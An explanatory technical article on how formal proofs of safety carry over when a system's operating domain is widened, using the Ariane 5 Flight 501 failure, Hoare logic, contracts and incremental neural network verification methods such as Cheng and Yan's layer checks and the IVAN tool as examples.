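# Keeping a Formal Proof Valid When a System's Operating Domain Is Widened

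## What a guarantee assumes: the Ariane 5 failure and the basic terms

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program, a controller or a neural network, meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Unlike a test, which covers one case at a time, a proof can cover infinitely many cases, but only those that engineers describe beforehand. They write down which inputs the system will receive, which states it can be in and how its surroundings behave. These assumptions make up the guarantee's operating domain.

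People often want to use a system outside the domain it was first checked for, as when a taxi company adds a district or an engineer fits an existing component into a new vehicle. Widening a domain means replacing it with a larger one that contains it. Parts of the old proof may then still hold, other parts may need repair, and some statements need a proof for the first time. In 1996 the European Ariane 5 rocket project widened a domain without checking which of these cases applied.

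### Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 satellite launcher veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (0.37 billion US dollars) and a year's delay. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent board to find the cause. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), traces the loss to the conversion of one number.

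The number, called BH for "horizontal bias", belonged to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the launcher's attitude and movement and sends these measurements to the main computer. BH indicates how precisely the unit has aligned its measuring platform, and its value depends on horizontal velocity. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On flight 501 BH exceeded that limit, so the conversion raised an error and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any error of this kind.

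The launcher carried two such units so that one could take over if the other failed. They had identical hardware and software, so the same value stopped both. The back-up failed 36.7 seconds into the sequence and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then transmitted a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees against the airflow, the boosters tore away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

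A few extra instructions would have caught the oversized value. The engineers knew about this kind of error, but each protection adds to the computer's workload, which they had capped at 80%. They analysed each operation that could raise such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

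The conclusion about BH was true for Ariane 4, the older launcher from which the project took the software, because BH cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, therefore called the accident a reuse error, because the analysis was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's. The board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood which values BH might take after lift-off. If the board is right, nobody had properly derived the conclusion about BH, even though it was true for Ariane 4.

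The routine that computed BH had no use in flight. It aligns the platform before launch, assuming that the rocket stands still at a known position. On earlier Ariane models, the engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force them to repeat the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepares for launch differently and does not need it, but the project kept it so that the software would be the same as on the earlier models.

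Testing did not catch the problem either. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so no one tested the unit against it. Simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the two units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered tests of the unit by itself to be enough. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

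The reasoning about BH was an ordinary engineering analysis that nobody had written as a formal proof or checked with a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that verifies every step of a proof. Still, like a proof, it drew a conclusion from an assumption, in this case about a range of values. A machine-checked proof resting on the same assumption would have been correct for Ariane 4 but would not have applied to Ariane 5. Its only advantage would have been that the assumption was explicit. The actual source code contained no reference to the reasoning, and the board wrote that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. It recommended that the programme identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values the equipment supplies, and that it include trajectory data in specifications.

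According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the programme decided to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, to stop processors from shutting down on a fault, and to test whether the unit covered its whole flight domain. Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, reports that flights 502 and 503 flew with the alignment task inhibited after lift-off, and counts both as successes. BH does not stay small on Ariane 5, so the engineers could not have kept the old claim by proving that it does, and had to change the system.

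### A guarantee over a domain

Many guarantees have the form

for all x in D, f(x) is safe.

D is the operating domain, f is the system, and the specification defines which outputs are safe. For BH, x could be the launcher's horizontal velocity and f the computation of BH, with an output being safe if it fits into 16 bits. Widening replaces D with D ∪ Δ, where Δ is the new part, in this case the higher velocities of Ariane 5.

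A proof for D also covers every subset of D. Hoare made this a rule of inference in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. If P{Q}R has a proof and S implies P, then S{Q}R follows. No rule extends a proof from a narrow condition to a wider one. Le Lann similarly argued that an old engineering design comes "for free" only if the problem it solved was at least as strong as the new one.

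A proof for D therefore does not show that f is safe on Δ, but it is still useful when Δ is added. The guarantee for D ∪ Δ is true exactly when f(x) is safe for every x in D and every x in Δ. As long as f and the meaning of "safe" stay the same, only safety on Δ still needs a proof. Verification engineers use the term "proof obligation" for a statement that must still be proved to establish the whole guarantee.

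Suppose a specification requires the output of f(x) = 1.2x to stay at or below 3. The guarantee holds on the interval [0, 2], where the output peaks at 2.4. The proof for [0, 2] remains valid when the interval is extended to [0, 2.5], so only inputs between 2 and 2.5 need checking. The output there peaks at exactly 3, so the guarantee still holds. No proof can extend it to x = 2.6, because the output at that point is 3.12.

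The domain can include 2.6 only if the system or the specification changes, and the possible changes affect the old proof differently. Capping the output at 3 leaves f unchanged on [0, 2.5], so the proof for that interval still holds. Lowering the factor from 1.2 to 1.1 reduces the output at 2.6 to 2.86, but it changes f everywhere above zero, so the old proof is now about a different function. In this example, a one-line argument carries the old bound over to the new function, because 1.1x never exceeds 1.2x for these inputs. For a retrained neural network, there is usually no such simple argument. Raising the ceiling to 3.2 keeps the old proof valid, because any output below 3 is also below 3.2, but someone must then find out whether the equipment that receives the output can tolerate 3.2.

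A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property automatically. For a complicated system it can rarely compute the exact set of possible outputs, so it computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all of them and possibly others. If this larger set is safe, so are the real outputs. Suppose a verifier can establish only that f(x) is at most 1.3x. On [0, 2] this gives a bound of 2.6, which is low enough to prove the property. On [0, 2.5] the bound rises to 3.25, which is too high, so the verifier finds no proof even though the property is true. A failed proof on Δ may therefore mean that the system is unsafe there or only that the bounds are too loose.

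Besides the inputs, a proof assumes a mathematical description of the hardware, the physics or whatever else surrounds the system. This description is called the environment model, or the world model in proposals for verified AI. For example, computers represent integers only up to some largest value, max, and machines differ in what they do with max + 1. On one kind of machine the operation has no result and the program never finishes. Another kind returns max, and a third starts again from 0. Hoare wrote a separate axiom for each. A program whose proof relies on one of these axioms can move to any machine that satisfies the same axiom. If the new machine does not satisfy it, the proof steps that use the axiom show where the program needs to change. The engineers who moved the Ariane 4 software to a new rocket had no such proof steps to show them what to change.

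### Runs through time

Splitting the domain into D and Δ works because f handles each input independently, so what it does with 2.4 doesn't affect what it does with 1. Many guarantees, such as that a car never hits the one in front or that an aircraft never leaves the runway, instead concern runs, the sequences of states a system passes through over time. Conditions may move from D to Δ and back during a run, and then the two parts can't be treated separately.

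In a made-up example, a system's state is one number, x, which starts at 0 and must stay between −3 and 3. Under the old conditions, each step replaces x by 1 − x. Under the new conditions, each step replaces x by −x. A run entirely under the old conditions alternates between 0 and 1, and a run entirely under the new conditions stays at 0, so both are safe. If the conditions alternate, beginning with the old ones, the run goes 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, 4 and breaks the limit on the seventh step. Separate proofs of the guarantee for D and for Δ would both be correct, but the guarantee would still be false for the two together.

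Such guarantees usually rely on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Hoare illustrated this with a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, starting with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. While y is no larger than r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The condition x = r + y × q is true at the start, and each pass preserves it because r decreases by y and y × q increases by y. Checking the starting values and one arbitrary pass therefore proves the condition for a run of any length.

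In the made-up system, "x lies between 0 and 1" is an invariant under the old conditions. The new conditions break it by turning 1 into −1, and no other invariant can prove the guarantee under them because the alternating run is unsafe.

In other cases a replacement invariant exists. Suppose each step replaces x by 0.5x + w, where w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, of size at most 1, and the safety limit for the size of x is 4. If x starts at 0, "the size of x is at most 2" is an invariant, because the worst step from 2 leads to 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. If the gusts can reach 1.5, a single step can take x from 2 to 2.5, so the invariant fails, although the system is still safe. "The size of x is at most 3" is an invariant for the stronger gusts, since 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 = 3, and 3 is below the limit of 4.

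Only the gusts changed in this example, but the argument about x had to change too. The stronger gusts can push x to values between 2 and 3, which the old proof did not cover. The new proof must cover the stronger gusts from the old states, and both weak and strong gusts from the new ones. So widening the set of runs can create more proof obligations than the size of Δ suggests.

### Contracts between components

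Contracts let engineers change one component of a large system without redoing the proof of the whole. A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. In the definition that *Pacti* (2023) uses, a component implements its contract if it satisfies G whenever its environment meets A. Engineers can prove that each component implements its contract and then combine the results.

Widening a component's domain means weakening its assumption. Contract theory gives an exact condition, called refinement, under which this does not affect the rest of the system. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) states that a contract (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ contains A₁ and G₂ lies within G₁, once both are in a standard form in which the guarantee counts as met wherever the assumption fails. *Behavioural assume-guarantee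 contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) describes refinement as stricter guarantees under weaker assumptions, and so for a larger class of environments. Every component that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one, so proofs that rely on the old one do not need to be rechecked.

The original contract for the function 1.2x assumes an input in [0, 2] and guarantees an output of at most 3. A contract that assumes [0, 2.5] and still guarantees 3 refines it. If the new contract instead assumes [0, 2.6] and guarantees only 3.2, it is not a refinement, and every downstream component that relied on the bound of 3 has an open proof obligation again. Similarly, if an upstream sensor that used to deliver values up to 2 now delivers values up to 2.4, someone has to check that the next component's assumption still covers them.

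When components work together, all their guarantees hold at once, and some components supply what others assume. The system as a whole still assumes whatever its components do not supply to one another. For a rocket, this includes the trajectory, which follows from the design of the whole vehicle. The supplier of one measuring unit cannot work it out from the unit's software.

Jézéquel and Meyer argued that a contract would probably have saved flight 501. They proposed a precondition on the conversion routine requiring that BH not exceed a stated maximum. Any competent team, they thought, would have checked every use of the routine against it and seen that Ariane 5 violated it. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, answered that their precondition would have missed the fault, because it applied to a number that was already an integer, whereas the error arose in producing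 the integer, and it set no lower limit for negative values. His more serious objection was that reviewers would have needed the Ariane 5 flight profile to judge the condition. The partners had deliberately left that profile out of the unit's specification because they believed the two rockets did not differ in any way that mattered.

Le Lann went further and argued that the fault was not in the software at all. He said that the range of a variable that depends on the rocket's speed is a matter of physics, and that the designers of the whole system must give it to the programmers. Garlington's objection about the flight profile seems hard to answer. The board's recommendations support Jézéquel and Meyer's view that the assumption should be stated explicitly, but a written assumption helps only if someone with the right data checks it against real conditions.

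### Widening and its costs

The car industry calls the operating domain the operational design domain. The standard SAE J3016 defines it as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of geography, time of day and environment. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the term mathematically, starting from a list of attributes such as road type, the presence of pedestrians and speed. All combinations of their values form the operational domain, and the operational design domain is the subset that satisfies a list of statements. In his example, the statements are that the vehicle drives on motorways, that no pedestrians are present and that its speed stays below 60 km/h.

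The conditions such a list omits matter as much as those it includes. Under what Shakeri calls a permissive reading, a specification that omits road type allows every type of road. The specification of Ariane's inertial reference system omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory, and the project in effect read it permissively.

The same list of statements can serve as a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a proof's assumptions still hold. The vehicle measures its current conditions and tests whether they satisfy every statement. The monitor can detect a departure from the domain only in attributes that the vehicle's sensors can measure, and Shakeri names measurement error as an unsolved problem.

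Driverless taxi services widen their operational design domain in steps, starting with certain streets, hours and weather and adding others later. A formally verified system that grew this way would need a proof covering the addition at each step.

The work such a step takes depends on discharging new proof obligations, repairing old proofs, and reusing what still holds. For single inputs, the new obligations cover those in Δ, and for runs they also cover mixtures of old and new conditions. An old proof needs repair if it relied on a limit of the old domain that has moved, as the invariant for the gusts did. Proof reuse means keeping the parts that survive unchanged, and the amount varies a great deal from system to system.

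Someone must still check that the larger environment model matches the world, which proof alone cannot do. Nobody can prove from the text of a program that gusts stay below 1.5 or that a rocket gains speed no faster than its predecessor; someone has to measure, or look up figures that another team already has. For Ariane 5, the figures existed and the check was feasible. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board judged that engineers could have run a ground test that would have exposed the failure, feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the launcher's rotation.

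## A lane-following neural network whose input range grew

A verifier can store its whole proof about a neural network as a list of number ranges, which engineers can test piece by piece against a wider domain. Cheng and Yan (2020) developed this method in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* and tried it on a small self-driving vehicle.

A neural network computes its output in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds them up, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The most common, ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. After training sets the weights, the network is an ordinary function f.

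Developers of self-driving cars can't foresee every input that such a network will meet. Two safety guidelines for automated driving, ISO TR 4804 and UL 4600, suggest that they watch for abnormal cases in operation, which they should then use to improve the network. Each new case enlarges the domain, and a full verification can take a very long time. Cheng and Yan therefore asked when a proof that f is safe on D also shows that f is safe on D ∪ Δ, with the network and the set of safe outputs unchanged.

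### The old proof as a chain of sets

A layer-by-layer verifier starts from D and computes a set S₁ that contains every result the first layer can produce. From S₁ it computes S₂, which contains every result the second layer can produce from points in S₁, and so on up to Sₙ for the last layer. If Sₙ lies within the safe outputs, the guarantee holds on D. Each set is an over-approximation, often a box that gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit.

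The step from S₂ to S₃ holds for all points of S₂, including those that no input from D produces. The chain after S₂ therefore does not depend on D, and any point in S₂ leads to a safe output, even if it came from an input outside D.

### Landing inside an old set

Cheng and Yan's Proposition 1 therefore states that if the first two layers map every input from D ∪ Δ into S₂, the guarantee holds on D ∪ Δ. Only the condition on those two layers needs a new proof, however many layers the network has.

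Repeating the old calculation on the larger domain will rarely prove that the second layer's values stay inside S₂, because a larger input box normally produces a larger box at that layer too. But S₂ is usually larger than the set of values the layer actually produces, so a more exact method may still prove it. Exact methods are too slow for large networks but can often handle two layers. Cheng and Yan chose two layers instead of one because they had observed that the usual over-approximations can lose precision after two nonlinear layers, which gives an exact method room to improve on them.

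Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Three neurons in the first layer compute

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)

n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and a neuron in the second layer computes n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃). Interval arithmetic works out the range of each neuron separately. Both n₁ and n₂ can reach 3, and n₃ can be as low as 0, so n₄ is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. The old proof therefore stores the range from 0 to 12 for n₄. If both inputs may now rise to 1.1, n₁ and n₂ can reach 3.1, and the same arithmetic gives 12.4. That is outside the stored range.

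No input brings n₄ near 12.4, however, because interval arithmetic adds two maxima that never occur together. The neuron n₁ reaches 3.1 only at x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = −1, where n₂ is 0, and n₂ reaches its maximum only where n₁ is 0. Cheng and Yan instead wrote the equations as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers (here 0 or 1, for whether a ReLU blocks its input or lets it through). The exact maximum of n₄ is 6.2, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.1. Since 6.2 is below 12, n₄ passes the check. It is the only neuron that matters in the example, so the rest of the old proof applies to the wider domain.

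If the check fails at the second layer, the verifier can try again at later layers (Proposition 2). It computes new, larger sets for the widened domain, one layer at a time. After each layer, it uses an exact method to test whether the next layer maps the new set into the old one. Once the test succeeds, the verifier can stop, because the old proof covers the remaining layers.

Even if the set of possible values grows at one layer, the set at a later layer can still fit inside the old one, because layers can discard differences. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum used to lie between −5 and −2 and now lies between −6 and −1. ReLU turns every value in both ranges into 0, so the neuron passes the same output to the next layer as before.

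Both propositions give sufficient conditions. If the new sets never fall back inside the old ones, the network may still be safe on D ∪ Δ, but the verifier must redo the whole chain and reuses nothing.

### Bounding the change at the output

Proposition 3 uses only a Lipschitz constant of the network, without examining its internal structure. The constant is a number ℓ such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most ℓd. If every new input lies within a distance κ of some old input, every new output lies within ℓκ of an old output. It is then enough to extend Sₙ by ℓκ on all sides and check that the result is still safe.

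In Cheng and Yan's example, D is the square of inputs from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, and the widened domain runs from 0.99 to 2.01. The new points farthest from the old square are the corners, at a distance of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, which they round up to κ = 0.02. The old outputs lie in [1, 8] and ℓ is 100, so the outputs can move by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. The new outputs therefore lie in [−1, 10], which is within the safe range of [−10, 10], so the guarantee holds.

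This argument takes almost no computation once ℓ is known, but it covers only a small enlargement of the input range. The old outputs stopped 2 short of the upper safety limit, so with ℓ = 100 the argument applies only to new inputs within 0.02 of a square that is 1 wide. The constant also has to hold at the steepest place in the whole input space, even if the network is nearly flat around Δ.

### The model car

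Cheng and Yan tested the layer check on a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera to follow a lane on a race track. Its network took a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and returned a number between 0 and 1, which set the next steering point's horizontal position in the image.

Cheng and Yan cut the network after its early layers and verified only the rest. The early layers are convolutional, meaning each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and the verification tools of the time were limited in what they could handle. The domain D was therefore a box of neuron values at the cut. For each neuron, the box ran from the lowest to the highest value observed on the whole data set, plus a buffer.

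Then they let the car drive and monitored the same neurons. Whenever an image pushed a neuron past its limits, they recorded the larger range, and the recorded ranges became D ∪ Δ. Such a monitor detects the missing part of the domain only once the car is in it, so on a public road the car would need some safe way to behave in the meantime.

A box of neuron values also doesn't describe an operational design domain, so a reader can't tell from it whether the proof covers rain. A wet track might produce only values inside the box, or one reflection might push a single neuron out of it. To claim the guarantee for a kind of road or weather, someone would first have to show which values the convolutional layers produce in those conditions. The property is limited too, because a network can keep its output within the fixed set for every point in the box and still steer towards the wrong place within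 that set.

Cheng and Yan did the proofs with ReluVal, a verifier that bounds each neuron's value by an interval, and split the network into two parts. After the input range widened, they had to check only that the first part stayed within its stored ranges. They also fine-tuned the network several times in succession, keeping the convolutional layers fixed. Retraining changes the function in both parts, so one check must show that the new first part stays within the old ranges, and another that the new second part produces safe outputs for everything in those ranges. These two checks can run at the same time, and Cheng and Yan counted only the time of the slower one.

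The table gives the time for each new proof as a share of the time for the original one.

| New proof for | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, wider domain | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
| Retrained network | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

In every case, checking the proof took between 6 and 30 times as long after retraining as after widening. Cheng and Yan attribute the 37.52% to the first network being so quick to verify that splitting it saved little. They published only ratios, so 0.16% could mean a second saved or a day, and they did not report how far the ranges had grown. All the checks in the table succeeded, so the figures show how long a new proof takes when the old one carries over, but not how often it does. Cheng and Yan acknowledge that problems can begin at S₁ when the network is retrained, in which case engineers may have to verify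 the whole network again.

### How often new inputs land inside

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, counted how often it happens on small image classifiers. The property to be proved was that the predicted class stays the same when the image is disturbed. In the stored proof, every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new inputs were images in which a 2 × 2 patch of pixels could take any values. Hardly any of these images belong to the old domain, because a pixel in the patch may change by far more than 0.1.

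In a network that recognises handwritten digits, with five layers of 100 neurons, the set for the patch lay inside the stored set in 61% of cases after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. Fischer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the increase. The over-approximations get looser with every layer, so one is more likely to contain another. The layers also gradually replace pixel detail with features of the digit, which brings similar images closer together.

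They also made the stored sets easier to match. After a proof succeeded, they stretched the box at a chosen layer for as long as the verifier could still prove the remaining layers safe. With these stretched boxes, called templates, verification ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast for patches and 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast for small changes of rotation, contrast and brightness. On small colour photographs, only about a third of the patches matched a template.

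Cheng and Yan's savings were probably so much larger than Fischer and colleagues' mainly because the two groups used different verifiers. Fischer and colleagues used one that makes a single quick pass through the network, so skipping half of the layers saves at most half of the time. Cheng and Yan used ReluVal, which refines its answer by repeatedly splitting the problem. The number of splits can grow steeply with the size of the network, so checking only part of it can save far more time. The networks and the properties also differed.

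Convolutional layers make reuse harder. A patch affects only the neurons that take it as input, but it can change their values a lot, while a box built from small changes everywhere is narrow at each neuron. The box can't contain the patch's effect until that effect has spread through the network, which happens slowly in convolutional layers. By then, few layers remain to skip. A camera-based network like the one on the model car consists largely of convolutional layers.

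Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, looked for the conditions under which templates fail. They ran 750,000 checks on each of twelve networks. With templates at the second and third layers, the setting from earlier work, templates could settle between 0% and 89% of the checks. At best, verification ran 1.91 times as fast as it did without templates. When few checks matched a template, the time spent comparing them made verification up to 14% slower.

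Their explanation starts with neurons whose value before ReLU can be negative or positive. The verifier can't determine whether ReLU will block such a neuron, so it has to allow for both possibilities and loses precision. A template must allow for every neuron that is undecided in any of the cases it covers. If different new inputs leave different neurons undecided, a template wide enough for all of them is usually too imprecise to prove anything.

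Networks trained for provable robustness generally matched more often than networks trained in the ordinary way, and on colour photographs the ordinary network never matched. Das and colleagues built a tool that tries 200 sample cases per image first and switches templates off if they won't save time. Where templates were useless, this cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. Someone planning to widen a network's domain could run a similar trial beforehand. The results also suggest that training a network for verifiability might make later widenings easier to verify, though this study did not widen a domain as Cheng and Yan did.

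### Proving a margin in advance

Engineers who know that a domain will grow can prove more than they need today. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, studied this for systems whose input set changes slightly at every time step and in which each new proof must be ready before the system uses the network's output.

Their verifier splits the input set into branches and bounds the output on each one. In their example, a small network takes inputs from −5 to 3, and its output must stay between −2 and 12. Bounding the whole range at once gives 0 to 13, which goes over the upper limit. After a split at −1, the bounds are 2 to 10 for inputs from −5 to −1 and 0 to 5 for inputs from −1 to 3, so the output stays within the required range.

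Suppose the lower end of the input range then moves from −5 to −6. The branch from −1 to 3 hasn't changed, so the verifier can keep its result and recompute only the other one. It could skip that too if it had originally proved the range from −6 to 0 instead of −5 to −1, since the outputs from 0 to 12 are safe. It would then only have to check that the new branch from −6 to −1 lies inside the proved range. Cheng and Yan's Lipschitz argument also works on a single branch. The Lipschitz constant is 2 and each new input is within 1 of an old one, so outputs from 2 to 10 can spread to 0 to 12 at most.

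Wei and Liu tried these methods on a network that predicts how a person will move, for robots that work near people. It had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The property required predicted speeds and accelerations to stay within limits. One of the input limits rose by 0.001 at each of 100 steps. Verification from scratch took 11.2 seconds on average. Reusing the branches cut this to 2.4 seconds, and adding the Lipschitz bound cut it to 1.4. Reusing the branches with a margin of 0.001 took 1.3 seconds, and all three together took 0.95.

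Adding the margin reduced the proof's coverage from the whole input set, as estimated from sample points, to 97%, because a larger set gives looser bounds and the verifier could no longer prove some of the branches. The remaining 3% may well be safe, but until a finer analysis settles them the guarantee doesn't cover the whole domain. A larger margin lasts longer but leaves more of the domain unproved. Wei and Liu suggest computing the next margin in the background while the current one still holds.

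The savings shrank when the input set changed faster. The Lipschitz bound also got weaker in deeper and wider networks, whose Lipschitz constants are larger. In a second test, on an image that grew darker at each step, reusing branches cut the time from 64 to 37 seconds. The margin and the Lipschitz bound did not help there, because both need a region already proved safe and the classifier was not robust.

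The largest possible margin would include every input for which the output is safe. Engineers would compute that set once, and each later widening would need only a check that the new domain lies inside it. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, point out that computing the set exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem for which finding even one can be very hard. They estimate it from samples, with a high probability that the error is small. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes a method that computes a smaller set, proven to contain only safe inputs, within an outer box that the user must choose first. Widening the domain beyond that box needs a new calculation, and so may widening it into a part of the safe set that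 the method left out.

### Restarting the solver

If a widened domain fits inside none of the stored sets, the exact solver's earlier work may still help. Cheng and Yan left this as an open problem because the solver's cuts may not stay valid when the domain widens. Cuts are extra constraints that speed up the search by ruling out useless candidates without removing any real solution. A cut derived for D may wrongly exclude points of Δ, and a proof that relies on it could miss a violation there.

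In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a solver gains by starting from its earlier answer. In one series of experiments, they enlarged the amount by which each pixel of an image may change. This alters only the constants that limit the inputs, not the equations that describe the network. For each part of its search, the solver has a bound written as a formula in those constants. It can insert the new values to get a valid bound, then spend its time only on the parts where that bound is no longer good enough.

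The experiments used three small networks for handwritten digits. In 1,780 pairs of problems, the solver could prove both the smaller and the larger range safe from scratch. Starting from the earlier answer cut the average time by 97.0% on one network, from 538 to 16 seconds, and by 88.6% and 95.8% on the other two. It also solved 170 problems on which the solver had previously reached its one-hour limit. The solver crashed on 67 further pairs. Bosman and colleagues chose this solver because its method of reuse can be inspected. They caution that it is not a state-of-the-art verifier, so a faster one might gain less. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses a verifier's earlier search after a change of weights, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) does so for a series of related properties of one network.

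Bosman and colleagues repeat the warning that cuts and bounds from the smaller range may no longer hold. The run from scratch provides a second answer for the 1,780 pairs but not for the 170 problems that had timed out, so the proofs for those 170 rely on the solver having handled its old cuts correctly.

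## Neural network verifiers that keep their earlier search

Most exact verifiers for neural networks use branch and bound, a search that breaks one hard proof into many easier ones. A finished search leaves a record of the divisions it made and the result for each part. When the operating domain widens, the divisions can be reused, but most of the results cannot.

### Branch and bound

A ReLU neuron is active when it passes on its weighted sum unchanged and inactive when it outputs 0. Both behaviours are linear and easy to analyse. Undecided neurons are harder because they can be active or inactive depending on the input, so a fast verifier has to over-approximate them.

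Branch and bound alternates between bounding and branching. The verifier first computes a bound on the network's output. If the bound meets the specification, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier checks whether it has found a real input that violates the specification. If it has, the search ends. Otherwise, it picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier then repeats these steps on each case.

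Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) must stay at or below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately by 1, so its upper bound on f is 2, which is too high to prove the property. If the first neuron is active, x lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, and the upper bound is 1. If the first neuron is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0, and the upper bound is again 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

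The cases form a tree. The original problem is the root, each split adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases the verifier settled without splitting further. With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ leaves, or over a trillion for n = 40. Verifiers stay far below that number by choosing carefully which neuron to split. Some split the range of an input instead, as Wei and Liu's did, but this becomes impractical for images with thousands of pixels.

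### Reusing the tree for an updated network

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* introduced IVAN, a tool that keeps the verifier's search tree when developers change a network's weights, for example by rounding them to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. The tree records only which neurons the verifier split, so it fits any network with the same layout. IVAN can start at the old leaves, compute a new bound for each one and split only those that fail.

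Starting at the leaves of the earlier search tree saves little on its own. A binary tree with n leaves has n − 1 other nodes, so this avoids just under half of the bounding steps. In the paper's example, verifying a network with four ReLU neurons takes nine bounding steps from scratch and five from the old leaves.

IVAN saves more by removing splits that helped little. It scores each split by the smaller of the bound improvements in its two cases, and deletes the split if the score is below a threshold. It then keeps the subtree below the case whose bound changed less and discards the other subtree. In the example this leaves three cases, which all pass. Deleting splits can't make the proof wrong, because the remaining cases still cover every input. If a remaining case is too broad to prove, IVAN splits it again, favouring neurons whose splits worked well before.

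The table shows IVAN's speedup over the same verifier starting from scratch. Values below 1 mean IVAN was slower. For the last three columns, the experimenters changed every weight at random by the stated percentage.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
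| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Colour photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Colour photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Colour photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN sped up hard problems the most. On the fully connected digit network with 16-bit weights, it solved one problem in 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5, a 43-fold speedup, because the search tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28. On 83 easier problems, IVAN was either less than 20% faster or slightly slower, but those problems took only 16 seconds in total. The collision-avoidance networks need large trees, which probably explains their large speedups.

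The gains disappear as the weights move further from the originals. When the weights changed by 10%, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

The paper also proves that the old tree will work if only the last layer changes and the change stays within a limit proportional to the margin by which the old bounds met the specification. A proof with a larger margin therefore tolerates a larger change, as in Cheng and Yan's Lipschitz argument.

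### From new weights to new inputs

IVAN's experiments changed the weights and kept the domain fixed. The old leaves still cover every case when the domain is widened to D ∪ Δ, because each neuron is either active or inactive for any input.

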